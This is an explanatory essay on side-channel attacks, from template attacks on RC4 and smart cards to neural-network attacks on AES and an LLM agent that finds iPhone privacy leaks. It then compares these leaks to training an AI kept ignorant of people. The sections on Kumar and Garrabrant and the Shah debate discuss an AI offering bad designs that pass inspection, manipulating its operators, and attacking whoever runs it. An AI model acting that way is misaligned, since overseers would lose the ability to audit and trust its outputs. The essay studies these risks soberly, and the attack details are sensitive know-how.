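Chari and colleagues attacked RC4, a cipher that first uses the key to shuffle a table of 256 entries. The table then keeps changing without outside input, so an attacker may get only one recording of the device using the key. A single recording looked useless, because two recordings made with the same key differed more than two made with different keys. Averages of five recordings were still ambiguous, and clear differences appeared only in averages of several dozen.

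The template attack needs one recording of the target. It works as follows:

1. Load the twin with each possible value of a small part of the key, such as one byte, and record a thousand or more traces for each value.
2. Average the traces for each value. The average is the *signal*.
3. Find the moments at which the averages differ most. For RC4 there were 42 per key byte.
4. Subtract the average from each individual trace to see the noise, and measure how the noise at each moment varies with the noise at the others.
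5. Take the trace from the target and subtract each of the averages in turn. Choose the value for which the remainder looks most like ordinary noise.

A *template* consists of the signal and the description of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the probability of a remainder **n** with *N* readings is

p(**n**) = exp(−½ **n**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ **n**) / √((2π)ᴺ |Σ|),

where Σ is a table that holds the variance of the noise at each moment and its covariance between moments.

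Much of the attacker's accuracy comes from knowing the covariances. Suppose a key bit changes one reading by 2 units, while noise in that reading has a standard deviation of about 4. Using this reading alone, the attacker gets the bit wrong 40% of the time. A second, equally noisy reading doesn't depend on the bit, but its noise has a correlation of 0.99 with the noise in the first. If she subtracts one reading from the other, most of the noise cancels out and her error rate falls to about 4%.

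In Chari and colleagues' RC4 experiment, treating the 42 readings as independent gave error rates of up to 35% for similar keys. When they accounted for the covariances between readings, they could identify the correct key byte among ten deliberately similar ones 99.3% of the time from a single trace. They estimated a success rate of about 95% for choosing among all 256 values.

An attacker can do better by keeping a short list of candidates for each byte instead of a single answer. She extends each candidate with every possible value of the next byte, compares the results with a longer stretch of the same trace, and drops the unlikely ones. The researchers estimate that the right 16-byte key would remain on the final list about 79% of the time, among fewer than 700 candidates. They extrapolated this from tests of only ten values for the first byte and 15 combinations for the first two.

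They also examined a smart card whose DES hardware resisted power attacks well. To defend against attackers who deliberately cause errors, the card verified a checksum of the key before loading it. That calculation handled the key bytes in ordinary memory and leaked enough to distinguish even bytes with the same number of ones. They argued that limiting how often a device uses each key may therefore not be enough. More recently, *Low Trace-Count Template Attacks on 32-bit Implementations of ASCON AEAD*, by You, Kuhn and colleagues, reported a 100% success rate from a single trace against software for Ascon, a new US standard for small devices, by combining templates with a search through the most likely keys.

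### What the profile saves

Profiling also protects an attacker from a wrong leakage model. The simplest correlation attack assumes that every 1 adds the same amount of power. In a dual-rail circuit, small mismatches between paired wires can make a 1 raise the power for some bits and lower it for others. If six bits of a byte raise it and two lower it by the same amount, counting ones gives half of the best possible correlation, and the attacker needs about four times as many traces. If four raise it and four lower it, the number of ones does not correlate with the power, and the attack fails with any number of traces. An attacker who has measured the eight effects on a twin device avoids both problems.

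She doesn't need a full template for this. Sanjaya and colleagues describe a simpler *stochastic model*, which uses a base level and one weight for each of the eight bits. She then estimates nine numbers for each moment instead of 256 averages, and can do so from measurements with a single known key.

Picek, Perin and colleagues (2023) say in *SoK*, a survey of neural networks in side-channel analysis, that unprofiled attacks may need millions of traces, while a profiled attack sometimes needs only one. That one excludes the traces the attacker has already recorded from the twin, her own copy of the target device. Building templates for all 256 values of one key byte, at a thousand traces per value, takes 256,000 traces. A profiled attack may therefore take no less effort in total, but the attacker can do most of the work on the twin, where nobody limits how many traces she records.

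### When the twin is not identical

No two chips are exactly alike, so a template built on the twin may not fit the target. Suppose a reading on the twin averages 100 units for a 0 and 102 for a 1, but the target draws 2 units more throughout. The target then averages 102 for a 0 and 104 for a 1, and both are closer to the twin's average for a 1. The attacker therefore labels almost everything a 1, and averaging more traces makes her more certain of the wrong answers.

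*Template Attacks on Different Devices* (Choudary and Kuhn, 2014) tested several ways of adapting the attack to different devices, using four devices and five rounds of measurement. A constant shift in the signal between devices is easy to correct, because the attacker can subtract each device's own average without knowing its secrets. Differences in the signal's shape are harder to remove. The attacks on graphics processors and keyboards also lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar hardware.

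Published results probably understate how difficult it is to transfer an attack from one device to another. Picek and colleagues knew of only one public set of AES recordings suitable for studying such transfer, and it came from unprotected software that is easy to attack. As a defence, Chari and colleagues suggested randomising the computation and preventing buyers from controlling the random numbers on their own devices, so that they can't build the accurate templates a template attack requires.

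### What the recording contains

Better analysis has a limit. If a secret *S* affects a recording *O*, and an analysis turns *O* into a result *A*, then

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; O).

This is the *data processing inequality*. In plain words, no analysis, however clever, reveals more about the secret than the recording contains.

An analysis can easily extract less information than the measurement contains. A noiseless reading of the number of ones in a random byte contains 2.54 bits of information about the byte. If the attacker records only whether there are more than four ones, she keeps 0.95 bits, and no later analysis of that record can recover the rest.

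The inequality doesn't limit what the attacker knew before she made the recording. Someone who knows English can work out more of a typed text from the sound of the keys than someone who doesn't, because she starts with fewer plausible texts. The difference comes from her knowledge of English, not from any extra information in the recording.

Information can also be present but infeasible to extract. Two blocks of a message and their AES encryptions almost certainly fit only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so they are practically enough to identify the key, but nobody knows a feasible way to work it out from them. By contrast, the ciphertext from a one-time pad contains no information about the message's content, so no future discovery could make it possible to extract any.

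Noise in a power trace permanently removes information, at least from that trace. Chari and colleagues say that each implementation sets a theoretical limit on how well any attack can do, and that an attacker approaches this limit by describing the noise accurately. They call the template attack the strongest possible in principle. In practice, the bell curve used to describe the noise is only an approximation, so a real template attack may fall short of the limit.

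*Perceived information* measures how much an attacker extracts with the model she actually has. For a secret *S* and a recording *O* it is

PI = H(S) + average of log₂ m(S | O),

where *m*(*S* | *O*) is the probability that her model gives to the true value. If the secret is a random byte and the model always gives the true value a probability of 1/128, the perceived information is 8 − 7 = 1 bit. At 1/256 it is zero, and at 1/512 it is −1, which means that she would do better to ignore the recording. It can never exceed the mutual information. Masure, Dumas and Prouff (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning for Side-Channel Analysis*, showed that training a neural network in the usual way, by rewarding high probabilities for the right answers, also maximises perceived information. Training thus pushes the network towards the limit, but it may stop well below it.

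### The same recordings, fewer traces

Early methods did stop well below it. In the DPA Contest, a public competition, entrants try their methods on a common set of recordings, called traces. Its *Hall of fame* lists five attacks by one entrant, Alexis Bonnecaze, that use different statistics. The best needed 5,908 traces to reach one of the contest's thresholds for success, and the worst needed 18,938.

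Neural networks brought a larger improvement, which researchers can follow on ASCAD, a public set of electromagnetic recordings of AES. Prouff, Strullu and colleagues (2018) released ASCAD and the source code of the attacked program with *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis*. Earlier researchers had often kept their networks' settings secret, so nobody could reproduce their results. Prouff and colleagues found that a network design from image recognition also worked well on traces.

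The program in ASCAD uses two-share masking, so the attacker has to combine readings from different moments. The network is trained on traces and the true values, but not the shares. Picek and colleagues conclude that it learns by itself when each share leaks and how to combine the readings.

The first networks recovered the key from a few hundred traces. Other researchers then tuned the design, first by hand and later with automated searches, and reduced the number further. By the 2023 survey, one group had recovered the key from a single trace, using networks with at most two hidden layers. Wu, Perin and Picek note that researchers had considered these recordings difficult to break only a few years before.

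The traces hadn't changed, so the information must already have been in them. Part of the improvement came from giving the networks more of each trace. Most researchers had used only a short section, chosen with knowledge of the random shares. This made the task easier but discarded useful readings from the rest of the trace, and later groups did better with longer sections or whole traces.

The one-trace result still makes the attack look stronger than it is. Even networks with randomly chosen designs did well on ASCAD, which suggests that it is an easy target, and some of its bytes leak in simpler ways than two-share masking should allow. ASCADv2, a second dataset from the same creators, contains 810,000 traces from an implementation that multiplies each value by one random number, combines it with another, and shuffles the order of operations. When Picek and colleagues wrote their survey,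 nobody had reported recovering the key from ASCADv2 without being given at least one of the random numbers.

When an attack fails like that, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was poor, as Picek and colleagues point out. Attacks can prove that a recording contains at least the information they extract, but failing to extract more doesn't prove that there is no more.

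### Agents that search for leaks

In all of these studies, people decided which secret to look for and which channel to measure. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave much of this work to AI agents, programs in which a large language model plans and carries out a series of steps. Their system, SCAgent, looks for ways an ordinary iPhone app with no special permissions could infer what the owner is doing in other apps.

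The system first uses an agent to try out popular apps and pick out actions that would reveal something private. A language model then reads system documentation and proposes measurements that might give those actions away, and a second model checks whether each measurement is documented, allowed and informative. A measurement counts as informative if a few test recordings give at least twice the accuracy of guessing. Finally, the system chooses a set of channels and trains a classifier on labelled recordings.

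The agent examined 1,433 actions, from which the researchers took 18 for detailed tests. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the system proposed 80 channels and accepted 39. It rejected 30 because they revealed too little, ten because iPhones don't allow an app to make such measurements, and one as a duplicate. Two older models did less well, with 34 of 60 proposals accepted for GPT-4o and 19 of 50 for Grok 3. (The paper's reasons for rejecting GPT-4o's proposals add up to 36, although only 26 failed, so that breakdown is unreliable.)

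SCAgent was 98.1% accurate at identifying which of 100 apps was in use and 96.7% accurate at identifying which of 100 websites the owner had opened. It also distinguished six actions in a health app, such as turning on pregnancy tracking, with 97.1% accuracy, but that figure is based on only about ten test recordings per action.

Xu and colleagues also compared three kinds of analysis on the same channels:

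| Analysis | App in use | Website opened |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, an older statistical method | 71.0% | 52.0% |
| Neural network designed for time series | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| SCAgent's method, built on a pretrained model | 98.1% | 96.7% |

With the channels fixed, better analysis nearly doubled the accuracy on websites. New channels added less. Using only channels that people had found in two earlier studies, SCAgent's analysis reached nearly 98% accuracy on apps and up to 93.6% on websites. The new channels matter more for defence. Blocking only the known leaks would achieve little, because SCAgent reached 95.0% on apps and 90.1% on websites without using any of the old channels.

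People still installed the apps, prepared accounts and wrote instructions that set out what the attacker could and couldn't do. The exploring agent ran on Android, so they also had to match its findings to the iPhone versions. They collected most of the recordings on modified phones, although the attack itself doesn't need one. Using the language models cost only about $2 per app to find sensitive actions and 22 cents for each batch of ten proposed channels.

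The agents still relied on what an attacker usually needs: documentation of the system, a fixed list of 100 answers, about 40 labelled recordings of each, and a test for every proposal. The profile carried over fairly well between similar phones. One classifier trained on both an iPhone 13 and an iPhone 14 recognised websites about 95% of the time on either, but the researchers didn't report a test on a phone model missing from the training data. On a recent version of the operating system, accuracy was 96.5% for websites and 82.0% for apps, though the app result used only four training recordings and one test per app.

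Xu and colleagues reported the channels to Apple in January 2026 and tried two defences. Updating the readings less often barely affected app recognition and left website recognition above 90%. Adding random noise to the readings cut website recognition to about 30%, compared with 1% for guessing, but it would make the readings less useful to legitimate apps.

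## Does the comparison carry over to an AI that is meant not to learn about people?

Every attacker described so far, including SCAgent's developers, knew what kind of secret they wanted before they looked for leaks. A *domain-restricted AI* would have no such aim. Its builders would train it only on a chosen subject, such as physics, and hope that it never acquires a *human model*, knowledge that predicts what people want, how they judge things or what they will do. It could still acquire one if the physics data also carries information about the people who collected it.

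### Why build an AI that doesn't know people?

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, imagine engineers who use a very capable AI to design a transit system for a new city. When they test it on fake city data, the designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies arguments and statistics in their favour. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, it can't aim for designs that merely look good, so a good-looking design is probably good. If it can predict what people approve of, it may offer a bad design that passes inspection, because such a design can be easier to find than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old tests instead of the material.

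Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 10% of an AI's designs are good, and that the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they approve nine good ones and nine bad ones, so half of the approved designs are good. Now suppose the AI has learned to make bad designs attractive, and the engineers approve 80% of them. They then approve 72 bad designs along with the nine good ones, so only about 11% of the approved designs are good.

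If an AI models humans, the engineers lose an independent audit, because the model raises the mutual information between the AI's output and the judgement of the people who check it. Leaving out human models doesn't solve the problem completely, because engineers who reject a flawed design and adjust the AI until its designs pass gradually select for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, since it acts only when the engineers step in and not throughout the AI's own search.

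They also worry about manipulation. An AI trying to deceive its operators or break into a secure system would do better if it could predict people's mistakes. Garrabrant later refined this point in a debate with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). His main fear is that nobody looking inside an AI could tell whether it was predicting people or manipulating them. This worries him more than the chance that an AI will slip from prediction into manipulation. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. An inspector would therefore do better to forbid all thoughts about people.

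Ignorance of people might also make accidents less harmful. If a programming error reversed the sign of an AI's objective, the AI would pursue the opposite of what its builders intended. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then fail at puzzles, while one meant to satisfy human preferences would work against them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

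### What the proposal would cost

The leading AI systems of 2026 learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so the proposal would require a very different kind of system. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in virtual worlds as one way to make an AI less likely to form models of humans.

They acknowledge the difficulties. An AI that is very good at proving theorems but knows nothing about people can't tell which theorems would help anyone. Somebody has to turn a useful goal into a precise task that doesn't refer to people, and such descriptions usually leave out something people care about. Even tasks that seem unrelated to people "leak at least a little information" about the motives behind them. This is obvious in the transit problem, which has human passengers, and less obvious in a set of abstract puzzles, which somebody chose, perhaps because they resemble problems that matter to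 people.

Shah's main objection in the Bensinger transcript is that the proposal gives up a good deal of human oversight. Shah and Garrabrant agreed that judging an AI's reasoning as well as its answers gives the AI more information about people. Shah guessed that it would multiply that information by ten for a physics system (a number he said he had made up) and add about 1% for a sales system, which has to understand people anyway. But an AI that gets no feedback on its reasoning might reach the right answers in ways that nobody understands.

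He also expected an AI kept from learning about people to perform worse, because many useful tasks require some understanding of people and because he thought an AI could learn to reason much more easily from people than through a process like evolution. He worried even more about systems far more intelligent than humans. An AI that knew only science at first might study the outside world to get resources, discover people and quickly learn enough to act against them, in which case its ignorance would protect people only for a while.

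Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such systems forever. He gave a deliberately far-fetched example in which a scientific AI helps to invent brain scanning, so that simulated people can do the work that others would give to an AI trained to imitate people. He doubted that an AI would learn much more from how people actually reason than from their theories of ideal reasoning. He thought the plan had only a small chance of success but deserved attention because few researchers were working on it and its risks were different in kind from those of human oversight. Shah thought that training with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work, but he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

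### Matching the terms

The phrase "side channels" came up in the same debate. Donald Hobson, a member of the audience, argued that an AI that learned from people solving equations would pick up more than the equations. Garrabrant granted that such channels exist in theory, but hoped that a system could do something great before they interfered. The comparison runs as follows:

| Term | Attack on a smart card | Training a domain-restricted AI |
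|---|---|---|
| Secret | The key | Knowledge of people |
| Leaking device | The chip | The process by which people chose, measured and recorded the data |
| Intended channel | The ciphertext | The subject matter, such as physics |
| Trace | A recording of the chip's power use | The dataset |
| Observer | The attacker | The learning program |

Knowledge of people is harder to define than a key. People are physical objects, so almost any fact about physics is also slightly informative about them. Hobson suggested setting aside whatever follows from physics and other background facts about the universe. If *P* stands for the facts about people, *D* for the dataset and *B* for the background facts, the leak is then

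I(P; D | B) = H(P | B) − H(P | B, D).

Mutual information here measures how much seeing the dataset would reduce uncertainty about people for someone who already knows physics. Garrabrant objected that mutual information is intractable to calculate, and suspected that the right concept didn't exist yet.

### What a physics dataset reveals about physicists

Rounding is a simple example of such a leak. In 2022, *Contest An Alien Message* challenged readers of the website LessWrong to work out what program had produced a file of 2,095 numbers, stored in binary and supposedly sent by aliens. One reader noticed that the early numbers were simple fractions, such as 13/10, 21/10 and −1/2, whose denominators had no prime factors except 2 and 5. The digits of 1.3 repeat forever in binary, as those of 1/3 do in decimal, so a sender who counted in twos would have had little reason to pick it. The author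 had started from 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5 and calculated everything else from them. The file was therefore good evidence that its author counted in tens, though nothing in it connected ten with the number of human fingers.

Units carry information about history. The speed of light is 299,792,458 metres per second, which isn't a round number, so whoever chose the metre and the second evidently didn't start from light. French scientists of the 1790s based the metre on the size of the Earth, and the second comes from dividing the day into 24 × 60 × 60 parts. A learner that knew about planets might guess roughly how large the Earth is and how fast it rotates. It would learn very little about people, and many other histories could have produced the same units.

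The choice of problems probably reveals more about what people want. If a chemistry dataset contains many experiments at 37 °C, that temperature presumably matters to someone. A learner that also knew biology might infer that the experimenters are warm-blooded and study bodies like their own, while one without biology would see only that the temperature is popular. Even the full list of experiments wouldn't reveal how a person reacts to a threat or a lie.

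Instruments can also leave clues about people in the data they record. An ordinary colour camera records three bands of light because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, so its pictures contain a clue about human sight, though not about what people like to look at. If nobody runs an instrument at weekends, its data has gaps on two days out of every seven. No motion of the Earth or the Moon repeats exactly every seven days, so the pattern suggests a convention among the operators, though it doesn't reveal what they do on their days off.

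### Faint patterns in large datasets

Builders who thought of these features could remove most of them by using units in which the speed of light is 1, adding random digits after the rounded ones and running their instruments at weekends. The history of side channels suggests that they would overlook others. The engineers who merged the teletypewriter's five spikes overlooked the height of the merged spike, the developers of Kyber overlooked a division, and processor designers assumed that discarded work did no harm. All of them were experts on those systems. The builders of a domain-restricted AI would have to check data from many laboratories, each with its own habits, with no standard list of leaks to check against.

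A large dataset can also make very faint patterns detectable. Suppose people reading a dial slightly prefer round numbers, so that the last digit is 0 or 5 in 22% of readings instead of 20%. One reading provides about 0.002 bits of evidence for this habit. After 6,400 readings, the excess is four times the typical chance fluctuation. With a billion readings, a learner could detect an excess of only 0.005 percentage points.

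The AI would not need anyone to point out the pattern. The neural networks that attacked masked AES found the leaks by themselves, although their trainers gave them the correct secret values.

However, repetition helps only up to a point. A billion readings with the same bias would confirm that bias but reveal nothing else. To learn about people in any depth, the learner would need many features that depend on different facts about them.

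### What the learner lacks

An attacker who targets AES knows the cipher and has a short list of candidates for each byte of the key. A learner with no concept of a person has no list of possible psychologies to test and no leakage model that connects a person's mind to the numbers that person writes down. An attacker can also practise on a duplicate device, but the learner has no equivalent, which would be another species whose traits it already knew. Even the eavesdroppers who worked without labelled keystrokes relied on their knowledge of English.

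The learner might therefore notice that last digits favour 0 and 5, and store this as another fact about numbers, without inferring a reader who likes round figures. In the table's terms, information about people would have leaked but the observer would have failed to recognise it, which is the most serious weakness in the comparison.

The learner does have some help, though. Its training rewards accurate predictions, so it will favour the idea of an operator who rests on two days in seven if that idea predicts the gaps best. General theories could also supply candidate explanations, since a system that knew evolutionary biology and game theory might work out what social, tool-using animals tend to be like. Another audience member in the Bensinger transcript went further, suggesting that an AI that reasons about agents in general might attack whoever is running it without knowing that they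 are human. Garrabrant found such reasoning frightening, though less so than reasoning about people, and wasn't sure that a very powerful system could do without it.

The learner's goal is also easier in one way, because a rough idea of how people think may be enough to mislead them. An attacker who recovers a key with one wrong bit can't use it until they correct that bit.

### A secret that nobody can replace

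If a smart card leaks, its owner can change the key so that the evidence already leaked is no longer useful, but there is no way to change the facts about humanity. Every dataset that people produce depends on the same kind of eyes, hands and motives, so an AI can combine evidence from all of them. Blinding and share-based masking, which use fresh randomness for each computation, don't carry over well either. Builders can randomise the last digit of a recorded number, but people can't pick new motives each time they choose an experiment.

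The evidence also stays in the dataset, so a more capable learner could find something that an earlier one missed, as happened with the ASCAD recordings.

### General relativity from a falling apple

The answer therefore depends largely on whether enough intelligence can make up for missing knowledge. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) used a story to argue that it can, to a surprising extent.

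In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140. Stars brighten and dim, one each second, in a binary pattern that stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. Its structure repeats every 32 bits and, approximately, every 16,384, so people arrange it as a grid of 256 rows with 512 cells each. After years of work, one leading theory is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and another is that it encodes a *cellular automaton*, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives, which is consistent with small movements of the objects but not with the automaton. Further grids let physicists work out the laws of motion in the senders' universe. Humanity turns out to be living in a simulation, and it eventually learns enough about the senders to trick them.

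Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. It might even think of Einstein's theory after one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. He accepts that there is a limit, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he argues that human scientists are far from reaching it.

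titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023). titotal takes the claim in a stronger sense, in which the superintelligence gives Newton's gravity a high probability after three frames and Einstein's a fairly high one after a frame of an apple and a frame of grass. The reply grants that a few frames would reveal a lot, including solid objects, three dimensions and acceleration. But the returns diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a fall contains almost nothing that the first twenty didn't.

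In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but a webcam can't detect this attraction between apples. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. titotal's figure for the resulting acceleration is about ten times too small because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass, but the conclusion still holds. In ten seconds, this force alone would move each apple just over a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. The webcam shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction. To measure the force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

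Many other theories fit the same frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship possibility slightly supports Yudkowsky's argument, because Einstein arrived at general relativity partly by reflecting that gravity and acceleration feel the same. titotal also admits to tricking the reader with the article's pictures of an apple and of grass, which are computer graphics made without using either law of gravity.

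### Evidence and computing power

Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. If theory A takes *K*(A) bits to write down and theory B takes *K*(B), then after seeing data *D* the odds between them are

log₂ (P(A | D) / P(B | D)) = K(B) − K(A) + log₂ (P(D | A) / P(D | B)).

The last term measures how much better A predicted the data. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same pixels for a webcam video of a falling apple, so this term is zero. If Einstein's theory took 100 more bits to write down, its odds would start at 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ and stay there no matter how many frames came in. If the two theories were equally simple, the odds would stay even.

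Yudkowsky is right that general relativity would be among the candidates, but this is a weak claim because Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory from the start. titotal is also right that the frames can't single out general relativity, because more intelligence doesn't help to choose between theories that make the same predictions.

Solomonoff induction also needs infinite computing power, and a real learner has to find the right theory by searching. In the 2022 contest, people had two weeks to do this and needed two days. *Alien Message Contest Solution* counts this as a point in favour of intelligence but calls the puzzle a little too easy, because the file used a standard human number format and contained the program's entire history instead of a few measurements of something larger. It adds that output from a cryptographic random number generator would have made the task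 nearly impossible. Such a generator can be a short program, so an ideal reasoner would find it, but nobody knows a feasible way to work back from its output.

Finding the format of a message doesn't reveal its meaning either. In 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message for an art project. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a father and daughter deciphered it after a year as a picture of five amino acids. Although they shared a planet and a biochemistry with the artist, Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded ‘Alien’ Signal From Mars* reports that people still disagreed about what the message meant. A shape in a real alien message could be a body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge, according to Science News' *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*.

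This kind of inference is also unusually easy in physics because the basic laws are short. Human psychology came from a long and partly accidental evolution, so a description of it is probably far longer. By the formula above, a theory that takes a million more bits to write down must predict the data a million bits better to score as well as a simpler one. A habit of counting in tens takes only a few bits to describe, so a learner might pick it up from a short list of measurements. A detailed account of how to deceive an engineer would need far more evidence, of many different kinds.

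## Do learning systems pick up information nobody meant to give them?

In several experiments, learning systems have used information their builders never meant to provide. These results are less relevant to an AI that is supposed to stay ignorant of people if the systems tested already had the concepts they needed. A model that has read thousands of pages about Paris may recognise the city from a few hints, but that doesn't show it could have worked out what a city is.

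### Circuits that used more than their wiring

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used a program to evolve a circuit on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one using 100 of the chip's cells. The program loaded 50 random configurations onto the chip, scored each one, and produced the next generation by mixing and randomly changing mostly the better ones.

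A cell switches within a few billionths of a second, while the slower tone repeats every thousandth of a second. An engineer would normally add a clock to measure such a long interval, but Thompson didn't provide one. Even so, after about 5,000 generations the circuit separated the two tones cleanly.

Thompson then held individual cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered. A few mattered even though no chain of wires led from them to the output. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that side-channel attackers also measure. The circuit did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and worked properly only near the temperatures at which it had evolved.

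Bird and Layzell (2002) report a similar surprise in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself. Some of the circuits that scored well instead amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna. They scored well because the score was based on the wave at the output, regardless of its source.

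The evolutionary search used no concept of radio, which shows that a search can exploit a channel without understanding it. But it kept these effects only because they raised the score, and the circuits used the computers' signals only as a convenient wave, without extracting any information about what the computers were doing. A domain-restricted AI could exploit people's preference for round numbers in the same way.

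### What an X-ray gives away

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained neural networks on medical images labelled with the race that patients had reported. Radiologists can't see race in a chest X-ray. But for random pairs of chest X-rays, one from a patient in a given racial group and one from a patient outside it, the networks scored the first patient as more likely to belong to the group 91% to 99% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

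The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body-mass index alone, for example, gave a score of only 0.55. The networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that a radiologist couldn't tell they were X-rays.

The way hospitals take chest X-rays may partly explain how a network can guess a patient's race from them. In *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-Rays* (2024), Lotter found that a network's guesses changed with the position from which the X-ray was taken and with simulated changes in contrast and cropping. If hospitals examine different groups of patients under different conditions, the image records those conditions as well as the patient's body. This doesn't rule out anatomical differences, and nobody has fully explained the result.

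The networks in these studies were trained with race labels, so they didn't have to discover the category themselves. In this respect the studies resemble a profiled attack. They show that the images contain information about race, but not that a network trained for another purpose would extract it.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from several American hospital systems. They found that a network could tell which of two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the small metal letter that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side.

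At one of these hospitals, about 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other, so a rule based only on the hospital scored 0.86 on the combined images. The network trained to detect pneumonia scored 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals but only 0.82 at a third, which suggests that it had relied partly on clues to which hospital an image came from.

The pneumonia network received no hospital labels with its images, but it could associate a certain letter in the corner of an image with disease. It didn't need a concept of a hospital to do that.

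### Naming a city from distances

Large language models can use hints spread over many training documents to infer a fact that no document states. This is called *inductive out-of-context reasoning* (out-of-context inference for short). It is one form of a broader phenomenon that Evans (2026) describes in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, in which a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning without any of that reasoning appearing in its context window.

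In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by *fine-tuning* language models, or training them further on a small, specialised dataset. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337". Each training document gave only the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney.

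One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second circle usually crosses the first at two points, and a third determines which one is the city. The researchers made this harder by adding noise to the distances and using only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't rely on a nearby city. It was trained on about 5,000 documents for each coded city.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, what City 50337 was, and it named the right city 56% of the time on average. When they asked which food was common there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%. None of the documents mentioned food, so the model had linked the code to what it had already learned about the country.

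The other four tasks used the same idea, with the following results for GPT-3.5:

| Task | What each document contained | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Flips of a named coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but the answers leaned the right way |
| Functions | An input and output of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions, unreliable for more complex ones |
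| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | The value of each hidden digit | About 80% probability on the right value |

The coin experiment shows that a model can combine evidence from many flips. An observer needs at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models rarely stated the bias correctly, but Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probability it gave to 80%. This worked for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4, so the models had learned more than they could reliably put into words.

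The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents directly into the prompt, without letting GPT-3.5 reason step by step. It did worse on every task than it had after training on them, and essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the parity problem. It had therefore probably inferred the earlier answers during training, where nobody could read the inference, rather than by recalling training examples and working through them when asked.

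GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Both models are now old, so their failures aren't good evidence of what newer ones can't do. But the datasets made the inference unusually easy, because every document was relevant to the hidden facts. In ordinary training data, the hints would be scattered among a huge number of irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of the time could infer anything dangerous this way.

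### Did the model already know the answer?

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on a newer model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. When they fine-tuned all of its layers, the model could hardly answer the questions about hidden cities and functions. It did better when they changed only one layer, with good results on the function 3*x* + 2 and some success with the cities. They think the smaller change worked better because it was less likely to overfit the training examples.

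The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which its layers gradually transform. Wang and colleagues found that during fine-tuning the model had mostly learned to add the same list, or a multiple of it, almost everywhere. Researchers call this added list a *steering vector* because it pushes the model towards a particular concept or behaviour. On the city and function tasks, training a single steering vector with the rest of the model fixed worked about as well as fine-tuning.

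This suggests that the model already has an internal representation of London, connected to everything it has read about the city, so training only has to connect the code to it rather than build the concept from distances. Wang and colleagues offer this as a loose hypothesis, and two results fit it poorly. The vector for a coded city barely resembled the difference between the model's representations of the code and of the real name, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors.

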